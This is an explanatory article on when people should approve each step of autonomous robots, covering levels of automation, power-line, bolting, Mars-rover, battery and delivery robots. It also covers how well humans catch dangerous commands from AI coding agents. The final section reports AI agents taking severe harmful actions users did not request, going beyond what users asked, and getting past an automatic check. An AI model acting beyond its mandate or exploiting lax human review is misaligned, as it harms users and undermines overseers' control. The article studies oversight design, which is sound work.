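# When a person should approve each step an autonomous robot plans to take

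## What an approval gate is and how it differs from other human control

An approval gate is a point at which a robot must stop until a person approves its next action. Engineers put these gates in robots that can plan and carry out work on their own but operate where a mistake is expensive or dangerous, such as on live power lines or the surface of another planet. The robot shows an operator the action it plans to take and proceeds only if the operator agrees. Otherwise, it has to propose something else or hand the work over.

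A system's gates together make up its confirmation layer. Step approval puts a gate before every step of the job, while plan approval puts a single gate before the job begins, after which the robot carries out the whole approved plan.

Both are forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while the machine runs its own control loops. Those loops run too fast for a person to approve each cycle. In *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), a paper on a Chinese power-line robot, the laboratory arm receives a new target position every 20 milliseconds. A gate therefore has to apply to a larger step that a person can picture and judge.

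### One job in twelve steps

For example, a robot on the insulated platform of a bucket truck may have to connect a lead to a live low-voltage overhead line. The lead is the wire that will carry current from the line to a customer or a branch. Such connections make up about a fifth of live work on distribution lines, according to *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control*.

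A draft specification from the China Electrotechnical Society (中国电工技术学会), *0.4kV 配网带电作业机器人技术规范*, covers such robots on 400-volt lines. For each wire it allows five minutes for stripping and five for the connection. The bare section must be more than 2 cm longer than the clamp, and the clamp must sit in the middle of it without pressing on the insulation. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Research on Live Working Robots for 10 KV Distribution Networks*, describe a robot for higher voltages whose left arm holds the wire still while the right arm strips it, and which then cleans and greases the bare metal. Together these operations give a job of about twelve steps:

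1. Find the line wire and the lead with cameras or a laser scanner.
2. Choose the spot on the wire for the joint.
3. Move the arms to that spot.
4. Grip the wire to steady it.
5. Strip the insulation.
6. Test the bare section for voltage.
7. Clean and grease the bare metal.
8. Change to the clamp tool.
9. Pick up the lead and fix it in the clamp.
10. Place the clamp on the bare section.
11. Tighten the clamp screw.
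12. Inspect the joint and withdraw.

The split is illustrative. An engineer could use eight steps or thirty, and the choice matters because under step approval the robot pauses at each one. Under the China Electrotechnical Society draft's clause on autonomous robots, the robot does the main work itself while a person helps to confirm, monitors, and can stop it in an emergency. The clause does not name the steps that need confirmation, so one approval or twelve would seem to satisfy it.

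Six arrangements divide the decisions in this job differently:

| Form of control | Who chooses the next action | Who sets it going | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Person | Person, by steering the arm | The arm stays where it is |
| Step approval | Robot | Person, twelve times | The robot waits at the current step |
| Plan approval | Robot | Person, once | The job never begins |
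| Veto | Robot | Robot, after a delay | The robot proceeds |
| Asking when unsure | Robot, with a person's help on doubtful steps | Robot, except on doubtful steps | The robot waits on doubtful steps and proceeds on the rest |
| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | The robot proceeds |

Suppose that at step 2 the software picks a spot on the neighbouring wire. Under step approval, the robot stops with that spot marked on the operator's screen, and an attentive operator refuses. Under plan approval, the operator can also refuse if the plan already shows the wire. But the operator approves the whole plan at once, including steps that depend on things nobody has seen yet, such as the state of the metal after step 5. Outdoors, conditions also change between approval and action. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* reports that wind moves the lines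 enough to put positions calculated beforehand off by centimetres.

With a veto, the robot announces a step and starts it after a delay unless a person stops it. If the robot has chosen the wrong wire and the operator spends a ten-second delay looking at the truck's outriggers, the arm goes to that wire.

A robot that asks for help when unsure works alone until a measure of its own uncertainty passes a limit, then stops for a person. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) describes something similar at the top of its four-level scale, where robots are as reliable as human experts and consult one when their software detects the need. The weakness is that the robot won't ask when its software is confident but wrong, which could easily happen when two wires look alike.

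Some systems fit none of the rows. The robot in *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* blends the operator's movements with its own plan by a weighted average:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_r + \alpha\,r_h$$

Here $r_r$ is the point the robot's planner proposes, $r_h$ is the point the operator's hand indicates, and $\alpha$ is the operator's share. When $\alpha = 1$, this is remote control, and when $\alpha = 0$, the arm follows the planner. At values in between, the operator influences every point of the path but never approves any of them, so no value of $\alpha$ creates an approval gate.

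### The ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to put such arrangements in order is almost fifty years old. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and proposed ten levels that run from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. The wording in general use dates from 2000, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In paraphrase, with the lead connection as the example:

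| Level | What the computer does | In the lead connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds the wire and steers the arm |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen shows every spot within reach |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows three good spots |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one spot, and the operator does the rest |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | **Approval gate** |
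| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | **Veto** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot reports each finished step |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The operator can look up what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | The robot reports only some events |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The operator has no part in the job |

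At level 5, a broken radio link stops the job without any extra safeguard, because the robot cannot receive approval. At level 6, the robot would proceed because it had received no veto, so it needs a separate check that the person's messages can still reach it. The robot of Xie and colleagues has a suitable check, although its designers built it for remote control. The ground station sends a signal every 2.5 seconds, and if none arrives within 2.8 seconds, the arm suspends all motion and locks until contact returns.

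A control with a time limit can still be an approval gate rather than a veto. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers data-analysis software that shares work with its user, describes a program that proposes to merge or split groups of data and gives the user some time to accept or decline. The program acts when the user clicks the accept button. If it does nothing without that click, the control is an approval gate with a deadline.

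The levels don't distinguish every form of control. Step approval and plan approval both count as level 5, although step approval has twelve gates and plan approval has one. Asking when unsure has no single level, because the robot operates at level 5 when it is unsure and at level 7 or above when it isn't.

Everyday labels are even less precise. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses four: human control, human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. Remote control matches human control, a veto roughly matches human on the loop, and full autonomy matches human out of the loop, for which the catalogue's examples include robot vacuum cleaners. Step approval counts as human in the loop, but so does any system in which people can intervene at any time and take part in most decisions, whether or not the machine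 ever stops for their approval. A contract that requires a human in the loop therefore doesn't necessarily require an approval gate. Developers using the catalogue are expected to specify what their chosen level means in practice.

Research on newer robots is similarly loose. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sorts them into teleoperation, semi-autonomy and full autonomy. In one of its examples of human checking under teleoperation, an experimenter approves each sentence before the robot speaks it, which is step approval. Another system comes close to plan approval by drawing the robot's plan on a screen so users can verify it before anything moves.

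### Why the gate sits between choosing and acting

Sheridan later co-wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

In the lead connection, the cameras gather images, and the software uses them to locate the wires. The software then chooses a spot and a path for the arm. The arm moves and the blade cuts. An approval gate leaves all four functions to the machine, but a person must approve the chosen spot and path before the arm moves.

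It makes sense to put the gate at that point because earlier there is nothing definite to approve, and an operator who receives only camera images has to do the analysis themselves. If the gate comes later, the blade may already have cut through the insulation, which can't be undone. At the gate, the operator has a specific proposal and the line is still untouched, so a refusal does little more than delay the work. This holds only if the robot is in a safe state, meaning it can wait without causing harm. It probably is before step 5. A long pause is harder to defend between steps 10 and 11, when there is a loose clamp on a live wire.

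The gate's position also has a weakness, because each proposal depends on three automated functions and an error in the first or second may not be visible to the approver. If the software has confused two wires and the screen shows only a green marker labelled "line wire", the operator cannot notice the mistake.

Approving a robot's actions also doesn't keep a person ready to take over from it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared ways of dividing a simulated control task between operators and a computer. Automating the carrying out of actions helped performance most while everything worked, but when the automation failed, operators who had no part in carrying out actions recovered worse. A person who has approved the fitting of a thousand clamps may never have fitted one with the robot's arm, so a design that relies on that person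 to take over needs to provide practice.

### The objection to a single ladder

The ten levels lie on one line, with the human at one end and the computer at the other. Shneiderman objects that this wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control, and calls the list "mind-limiting". The paper's alternative is a chart with separate axes for automation and human control. Airbags and pacemakers are high on automation and low on control, because there is no time for a person to act. Riding a bicycle is low on automation and high on control. Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both, as in surgical robots that let a surgeon make finer cuts.

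The objection applies well to approval gates. A robot that finds the wire, plans the path, strips, clamps and inspects, but stops twelve times for permission, is both highly automated and closely controlled. Yet it ranks halfway up the ladder, below a robot with cruder software that acts without asking. Better wire tracking would improve the robot's automation without changing how much control the operator has.

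However, the second axis also has a limitation. It measures how much control a design offers a person, so an approval gate would still score high even if the operator approved every step without reviewing it.

Sheridan remarked in 2000, as quoted by Shneiderman, that the published levels of automation had been "taken more seriously than were expected". In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explained that the levels in the 1978 report were meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and were never intended as guidance for design.

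The ten levels still work for that original purpose. They make a designer specify whether the machine waits for approval or proceeds unless someone objects, which phrases like "human oversight" leave out. They are also useful for surveys. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* used them to sort its systems and found only five of the levels in use, with little work at the higher levels. The levels don't help in deciding whether a particular robot should have a gate, which depends on what a wrong step would do and how likely the approver is to notice it.

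### Stop buttons, interlocks and hold-to-run switches

Robots with approval gates usually carry other safety devices as well, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another.

An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot at any moment. The China Electrotechnical Society draft gives this stop the highest control priority and requires the robot to halt within 100 milliseconds and stay locked until someone releases the stop. Testers press the button during stages of the job such as locating, stripping and tool changes, and check that the robot can resume.

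A stop button helps only after somebody has seen the problem. The draft allows the tip of the arm to move at up to 0.2 metres per second. At that speed, the tip travels 20 cm if the operator takes one second to react, and it may travel another 2 cm while stopping. The minimum clearance between the robot's other parts and a neighbouring live wire is 10 cm, unless there is an insulating cover, so the button may not stop a movement toward the wrong wire in time. An approval gate instead holds the arm still until a person approves the movement.

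An automatic interlock blocks an action, without human involvement, unless some physical condition holds. Shneiderman's example is the reverse thrusters on jet aircraft, which pilots can engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. On the power-line robot, the China Electrotechnical Society draft requires a tilt sensor that cuts power to the arm when the platform leans past a preset angle, for instance 3 degrees. Xie and colleagues add a collision check on each commanded path before the arm receives it.

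Interlocks are one way to enforce operating limits, the bounds on place, speed, force or type of action that engineers set in advance. Fatigue does not affect them, and they are probably a better choice than a person for any condition that a sensor can measure. But they cannot check whether an action serves the purpose of the job. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the tool of a remotely controlled substation robot away from the neighbouring switch and leaves the selected switch free. If the operator has selected the wrong switch, the filter protects the wrong neighbour. An approval gate is meant to have a person check such things as whether the selected switch or wire is the one on the work order.

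A hold-to-run switch lets the robot move only while a person keeps a button or grip pressed, so the robot stops if the operator faints or walks away. The switch shows that somebody is present, but not that they have judged the next step, because they can keep holding the grip while the arm moves toward the wrong wire.

The gate relies on human judgement more than any of the other devices do, and that judgement can fail in two well-known ways. Habituation is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. A three-phase connection that repeats the twelve steps for each wire produces 36 of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when one can see evidence against it. Shneiderman describes a related problem in cars, where the name "Autopilot" suggests more than the system can do and may make drivers less vigilant. The approver's catch rate,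 the share of wrong steps that he or she rejects, shows how much these problems affect a gate.

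## How infrastructure and field robots use human approval now

Some robots that tighten bolts, dismantle batteries or drive on Mars stop for a person's approval. Most of them stop once per job, and one stops after every step. On power lines and in street deliveries, people often steer the robot themselves or step in when it gets stuck. The published trials of these systems did not measure how often people caught bad plans, but they do report when the robots stop for approval, what happens after a refusal and, in a few cases, how long the work takes.

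### Bolting pipes together, with a gate after every step

In one experiment, 67.6% of participants made errors when they tightened a sequence of five bolts by hand, such as following the wrong order, even with a calibrated torque wrench. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) cite that result in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* and describe a robot arm that tightens the clamp joining two pipes. They designed it for places such as IFMIF-DONES, a planned facility for testing fusion reactor materials, where radiation makes it dangerous to send a person in.

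The robot handles one bolt in six steps:

1. **Approach:** the arm moves close enough for its camera to see the bolt.
2. **Identification:** vision software estimates the bolt's position.
3. **Coupling:** the arm fits its socket onto the bolt.
4. **Tightening:** a motor turns the bolt until it reaches the set torque.
5. **Releasing:** the motor turns back slightly to free the socket.
6. **Distancing:** the arm retreats to a safe position.

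After each step, the robot stops until the operator validates the result. After step 2, the operator checks the position the software found before the arm moves onto the bolt, so a refusal prevents the mistake. After step 4, the bolt is already tight, so a refusal means redoing the work.

The operator's screen shows a live 3D model of the arm and its surroundings, the planned path, and video from a camera at the arm's tip. Separate graphs show contact force and tightening torque. For steps that move the arm, the operator can rehearse the path on the model before sending it to the robot.

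If the operator refuses, the software returns the arm to its last known safe state. The operator then either has the robot repeat the step or takes over with a haptic device, a stylus that steers the arm and pushes back when the arm meets resistance. The operator cannot make a small correction, such as nudging a socket that is a few millimetres off, while the robot continues with the step.

Pagliara and colleagues tested three faults on a real arm and a real pipe clamp.

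The arm tried to fit its socket onto a misaligned bolt 40 times, following a scripted path. In 20 trials the controller let the arm give way on contact, and in the other 20 it held the arm rigidly on course. Giving way reduced the average peak force from 163 to 50 newtons. All 20 rigid trials ended in a safety stop that a person had to reset, and none of the others did. No operator reviewed the arm's proposed actions in this test, so the results are evidence for letting the arm give way, but not for or against requiring human approval.

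In the test of a wrong bolt position, the researchers gave the robot a position that was 4.3 cm off. The gate after step 2 is meant to catch this error, but the experiment assumed that the operator missed it and approved the step. The operator then noticed the error on the camera picture while the arm was moving, stopped the arm and fitted the socket by remote control. A robot without gates could have recovered in the same way if somebody was watching. The test therefore shows that remote control works as a backup, but it doesn't measure how often an operator would have refused approval at the gate.

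When the bolt-turning motor failed, the operator tightened the bolt by steering the whole arm, alternating between coupling and turning because the arm's joints could not rotate far enough in one go. This worked in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the arm collided with itself. The operator hadn't noticed the danger, although the screen showed the arm's posture. The operator needed between 3 and 10 seconds to take over from the robot. The same experienced operator did all 20 trials, so other people may well do worse.

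The researchers simulated much of what surrounds the gate. The system had no vision software, and they supplied the bolt's position themselves. They also caused the faults, so the trials don't measure how often faults arise in normal work. The arm handled one bolt of one size, over a local network with almost no delay. Nobody tested the finished joint for leaks. The operator validates the work from torque readings and camera pictures, and a joint can leak even when both look right.

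Part of the argument for the design is that it saves time. At JET, a former fusion experiment in England, operators who steered a robot throughout needed a median of 163 to 240 seconds per bolt, depending on their experience. Published autonomous systems take about 5 seconds. Pagliara and colleagues reason that one person could in principle supervise several robots, because a bolt without complications takes up none of the operator's time. This leaves out the six validations. If each took 5 seconds, the operator would spend 30 seconds on a bolt that the robot handles in 5. That would still be much faster than remote control, but a single robot would keep the operator busy almost all the time.

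The gates would justify that time only if they caught errors that the software misses. An autonomous bolting system that the paper uses for comparison recognises five kinds of failure. It retries after one of them and calls a person for the other four. In tests on ten industrial parts, it detected failures without a mistake. With a detector that good, a system that calls a person only after a failure might need far fewer than six pauses per bolt. But the tests covered position errors of up to 4 mm, about a tenth of the error in the experiment with the wrong bolt position.

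### Live power lines

The China Electrotechnical Society's draft for 400-volt lines covers both autonomous and collaborative robots. A collaborative robot needs a live-line worker to help it recognise the wire or carry out some of the steps, and people must confirm its work instructions on a dedicated terminal.

For autonomous robots, the obvious thing to confirm is where on the wire the robot will work. The draft allows either the robot or a person to choose that spot after the cameras or laser scanner has located the wire. The operator follows the work through pictures the robot sends to a portable control terminal.

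The draft has no rule for what happens after a person refuses a step, but it does cover a robot that has to abandon a step midway. If a tool loses communication for a long time, it must reset itself so that the robot can leave the work area. If the tool has lost power or cannot reset, a worker must be able to release it by hand or with an insulated pole. These provisions would also be useful after a refusal, because a robot gripping a live wire isn't in a safe state until it can let go.

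The draft also sets time limits for each task:

| Task | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting a lead | 10 minutes per wire |
| Connecting a lead | 5 minutes for stripping and 5 for connecting, per wire |
| Fitting an earthing clamp | 5 minutes for stripping and 3 for fitting, per wire |
| Fitting or removing a fault indicator | 5 minutes each |
| Trimming a branch | 10 minutes per cut |

It is unclear whether these limits include the time the robot spends waiting for confirmation. If they do, twelve approvals of 10 seconds each would use two of the ten minutes allowed for connecting a lead. A manufacturer under that pressure has a reason to require fewer or quicker approvals, and quicker approvals may be less careful.

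The Chinese draft prescribes tests for the emergency stop, the radio link, the control commands and how accurately the robot finds a wire. None of them checks whether an operator would refuse a wrong position, so a robot could pass every test with an operator who approves everything.

Two live-line workers steer the TST-Bot, a prototype for medium-voltage lines from France's electricity distributor Enedis. They stand on the ground, up to 40 metres away, and each controls one of the robot's two arms (Hirtz, Plot and Iweins, 2026, *TST-Bot*). The robot proposes no actions for them to approve or refuse. Each worker sees the pictures from all four cameras, and a supervisor watches them on a third control unit. Each arm has its own colour, which also appears on the screen of the worker steering it.

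The robot fits bird protection, greases overhead switches, operates jumpers (the short conductors that link two sections of line) and installs temporary switches. These four jobs make up around half of live work on the network. The arm passed laboratory tests in strong electric and magnetic fields and with electric arcs, and the first trials on a training network ended successfully in November 2024. Enedis then planned for four teams to use the robot on the real network during 2025, before deciding on a wider rollout. Hirtz and colleagues give no working times or error rates.

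TST-Bot needs three people to run one machine, which is a lot of labor for close control. But remote control can still be faster than manual work. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) reports that a remotely controlled robot can install a set of grounding rings on a 10-kilovolt line in 25 minutes, compared with about 60 minutes by hand, and that 26 provincial and municipal power companies in China have deployed the technology. Some of the saving may come from skipping tasks such as covering nearby parts with insulation. A utility that compares an autonomous robot only with manual work could therefore credit autonomy with time savings that remote control already provides.

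### Perseverance and the cost of waiting for Mars

The Perseverance rover is too far away to steer directly. Its drivers on Earth normally sketch a route as waypoints, where the rover starts a new set of instructions, and send the whole plan at once. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove two routes with waypoints from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, describes how the AI used orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify boulder fields, sand ripples and other hazards, then plotted a continuous path around them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

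Engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that covered more than 500,000 variables to check its projected positions and look for hazards. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Otherwise they made only minor changes before sending the plan.

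This is plan approval, but the approvers could also correct part of a plan without rejecting all of it. Rejecting the plan would also have done little harm, because the rover was parked and could wait for a better route. JPL's release describes the route as planned by AI "without the input of human route planners". According to Anthropic, that was true of Claude's draft, but the plan the rover received included human input.

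The engineers made the correction at the sand ripples using information that the planner lacked. That is a good reason to have an approver, but it may not last. If the engineers give Claude the ground photographs next time, they will need another advantage over it to find its mistakes.

Step approval would have been hopeless for these drives. Suppose that the rover had stopped after every ten-metre segment, sent its pictures home and waited for permission to continue. A signal took about 20 minutes to cross the distance, so each approval would have cost at least 40 minutes. For the 246-metre drive on 10 December:

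$$T_{\text{wait}} = \left\lceil \frac{246\ \text{m}}{10\ \text{m}} \right\rceil \times 40\ \text{min} = 25 \times 40\ \text{min} = 1{,}000\ \text{min} \approx 17\ \text{hours}$$

The actual drive took two and a half hours. The estimate is also low, because it assumes that the radio link is always open and that engineers answer instantly. Even at the average distance between the planets, where a signal's round trip takes about 25 minutes, the waiting would total more than ten hours.

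The result depends heavily on the size of a step. Human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. If a person had to approve each step at that spacing, the same drive would need three approvals and two hours of waiting, which is slow but possible. A mission might accept that delay on dangerous ground, such as the sand where an earlier rover, Spirit, got permanently stuck in 2009.

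The engineers approved the waypoints, but Perseverance's own navigation software determined the exact path between them, steering around obstacles. JPL's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

The rover safely completed drives of 210 and 246 metres. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. That estimate comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in it. Two successful drives are also too few to show how often Claude would propose a dangerous route or how often the reviewers would notice.

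### Taking apart electric-vehicle batteries

Battery packs differ so much between car models that a fixed robot program soon becomes useless. Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues built a system in which two robot arms carry out requests that an operator types in ordinary language, such as an instruction to remove one battery cell (*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, 2025).

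Vision software lists the parts it detects. A language model then produces up to six candidate plans, each an ordered list of parts to remove, including screws or cables in the way. The same model, with different instructions, selects a plan that follows the rules, and a simple program deletes from it any part that does not appear in the scene.

The operator sees the detected parts in a picture and a 3D view, with one list for each arm. If the lists match the request, the operator presses "Go" once to approve the plan for the whole job, and the arms carry it out. An operator who dislikes a list can change the order or type a new request. The operator can also interrupt the arms later and have the system plan again.

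Seven volunteers who had never controlled a robot tried the system after a short training session. Each made two requests, one per arm, and approved the resulting plans. The volunteers said the system had planned all 14 requests as they intended. They took 198 seconds on average before pressing "Go". An expert who entered the coordinates by hand needed about 300 seconds.

That comparison is weak. The 300 seconds are the mean of three runs by one person on three parts chosen for the purpose, while the volunteers made up their own requests. There was no control group, and Erdogan and colleagues offer the figure only as context. The time saved also appears to come mainly from replacing manual entry with typed requests, and the pilot did not include a version without the approval.

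The perfect score deserves more suspicion. In a much larger offline test, with 600 requests on 200 real scenes, the best version of the planner got the full sequence right 82.4% of the time. If the volunteers' requests had been equally difficult and independent of each other, the chance of 14 correct plans in a row would have been

$$0.824^{14} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7%. The volunteers may have been lucky or made easier requests. But they may also have approved plans that an expert would have marked as wrong. The pilot cannot distinguish these explanations, because a plan counted as a success when the volunteer confirmed it. An error that the approver overlooked would have gone into the results as a correct plan.

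The volunteers rated their workload at 15 on a scale from 0 to 100. A score that low is equally consistent with carefully checking a short, clear list and with only glancing at it. The planner checks the order of the parts but not whether an arm can reach or grip them, so an operator could approve a list that looks sensible but that the robots can't carry out.

### Delivery robots that call for help

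Delivery robots in Seoul drive themselves, with no regular approval gates, and involve a remote operator when they need one. This is a form of asking when unsure. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) describes more than 20 of these robots, which deliver groceries in the area around one store in the Gangnam district for the delivery service Baemin.

The 99.2% figure comes from Baemin's operator, Woowa Brothers, which announced it on 2 December 2026. Lim (2026) also names the company as the source in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, and there seems to be no independent study behind the figure. It is a share of distance, although the headline of Lee's article presents it as a share of journeys. If a person steered a robot for 20 metres of every 2.5-kilometre trip, the robot would cover 99.2% of the distance alone and still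 need help on every trip. Time spent waiting at a kerb while an operator works out what to do also adds nothing to the assisted distance.

Two other figures are more useful for staffing such a service. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, although Woowa Brothers has not given that level. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that the fan-out, the number of robots one person can serve, rose from two or three at the launch in February 2025 to more than ten by April 2026, and is now more than 20.

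Woowa Brothers credits a change in its monitoring system for making its robots faster. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now assigns them a task only when a robot needs help. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17% while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%, which implies the robots travel about 40% faster. The company also improved its maps over the two years, so the monitoring change probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

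Rojas (2026) claims in the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that remote staff steer the Seoul robots through every crosswalk, but Lee's report, the source of the Seoul figures, does not support that. Rojas also reports that Serve Robotics, an American operator with more than 2,000 robots, cut interventions by a third with new navigation software.

If remote operators wait for a robot to request help, they can miss its mistakes, as happened with one of Serve's robots in Los Angeles. The robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said that no remote operator was in control, and that the software, which should have predicted the man's movements and given way, had put the robot in his path. The robot was not stuck, so nothing triggered a request for help. On a pavement, a mistake like this is usually minor and the robot can stop.

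### Operator error at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

People also make mistakes when they give the commands themselves. At the June 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall and climb stairs. Their operators worked out of sight of the course, over a communications link that the organisers deliberately degraded.

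Christopher Atkeson and colleagues later collected the teams' own reports in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They concluded that operator error was the greatest threat to the robots' stability and performance. Operators made mistakes under pressure, especially if they had not practised in realistic conditions. The paper recommends simpler controls and robots that can survive a wrong command.

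These operators were mostly directing robots, while an approver has the easier task of judging a finished proposal. But an approver who rejects a proposal often has to take over, and then faces the same difficulties. The bolting arm's controller provides a modest safeguard for that situation by ignoring any commanded position too far from the arm's current one. Even so, the arm's one failed recovery happened while a trained operator was steering.

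### What the cases have in common

| System | Gates in one job | What happens after a refusal or a call for help | Evidence that approvers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolting arm | Six | The robot repeats the step or the operator steers | None, because the test assumed a miss at the gate |
| 400-volt line robots under the Chinese draft | Not specified | Not specified | None required |
| TST-Bot | None | Does not apply, as the workers steer throughout | Does not apply |
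| Perseverance | One | Engineers correct the plan | Some corrections, but no count of missed errors |
| Battery robots | One | The operator edits the plan or makes a new request | None, because the approvers judged their own success |
| Seoul delivery robots | None | A remote operator steps in | Does not apply |

Robots have fewer approval gates when it is less practical to wait for a person. The bolting operator can answer within seconds and gets six gates per bolt, while the engineers on Earth need at least 40 minutes and use one gate per drive. In Seoul, one person could hardly respond to 20 robots that all stopped at every kerb. The number of gates is a poor guide to the danger of the work, since a lost rover would cost far more than a badly fitted pipe clamp. Where approval at every step is too slow, engineers have put more effort into the one approval they have time for, as with the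 simulation for Perseverance.

The robots that need human approval can also wait for it. The battery arms have not started when the operator reads the list, the rover is parked, and the bolting arm can return to a safe state. A live-line robot can't wait once a joint is half-finished, which is probably a reason to put most of the approval steps before it touches the wire.

Most of these systems also depend on people who can do the job without the robot's help. The bolting operator must be able to tighten a bolt by remote control, and the rover's drivers needed to know how to plan a route to improve Claude's. An organisation that adds an approval step to save on skilled staff may still need those staff when the approver refuses an action. The battery pilot did not have this problem because its volunteers had no need to refuse anything.

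The largest gap is in the last column of the table. To fill it, researchers would have to show approvers some proposals that the researchers know are wrong (seeded errors), block those proposals from execution, and count the refusals. The bolting experiment came close, with an operator at the screen and a bolt position that was wrong by a known amount, but the procedure assumed that the operator would approve.

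## How many wrong steps an approver catches

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous computer command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers supervised a software agent, an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with a robot, so designers have to judge how far the result applies to their own approvers. Experiments with pilots and drone operators help, because these people supervise machines that move.

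### The trial with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, the product in the trial, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Under manual approval, a form of step approval, it shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it.

Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request as a seeded error, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the request ran nothing dangerous, because only the text on the screen had changed.

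With so many testers, chance explains little of the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but the design can't fully confirm it because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approve requests without reading them may also reach the fiftieth request sooner, which would put more careless testers in the late group. The drop should still worry anyone planning approval gates for a power-line crew, because at 36 requests for a three-phase connection, the operator would pass 50 during the second job.

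In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most single requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

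Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default in a product it sells, so it had an interest in the outcome. It did not report how often the testers or the check wrongly rejected a command in the trial, even though a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. In a separate test, the check missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

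Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if people read requests to approve those changes more carefully than the testers read theirs.

### What carries over to robots

A robot's approver will probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. A live-line worker standing near the robot could be injured by a wrong step. This advantage is smaller when the operator sits in a distant control room.

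A movement is also easier to judge than a command, whose effect the approver has to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One request was to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. An approver has the same problem when a robot asks for permission to "execute step 5", but not when it draws its planned path on a picture of the wires.

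However, the commands in the trial were clearly dangerous, and many robot errors would be harder to see. For example, a clamp on the neighbouring wire looks much like a clamp on the right one.

Wrong steps should also be rare in a robot that is good enough to deploy, and their rarity seems to affect how many an approver catches. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people with no professional software background each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the ones that went too far.

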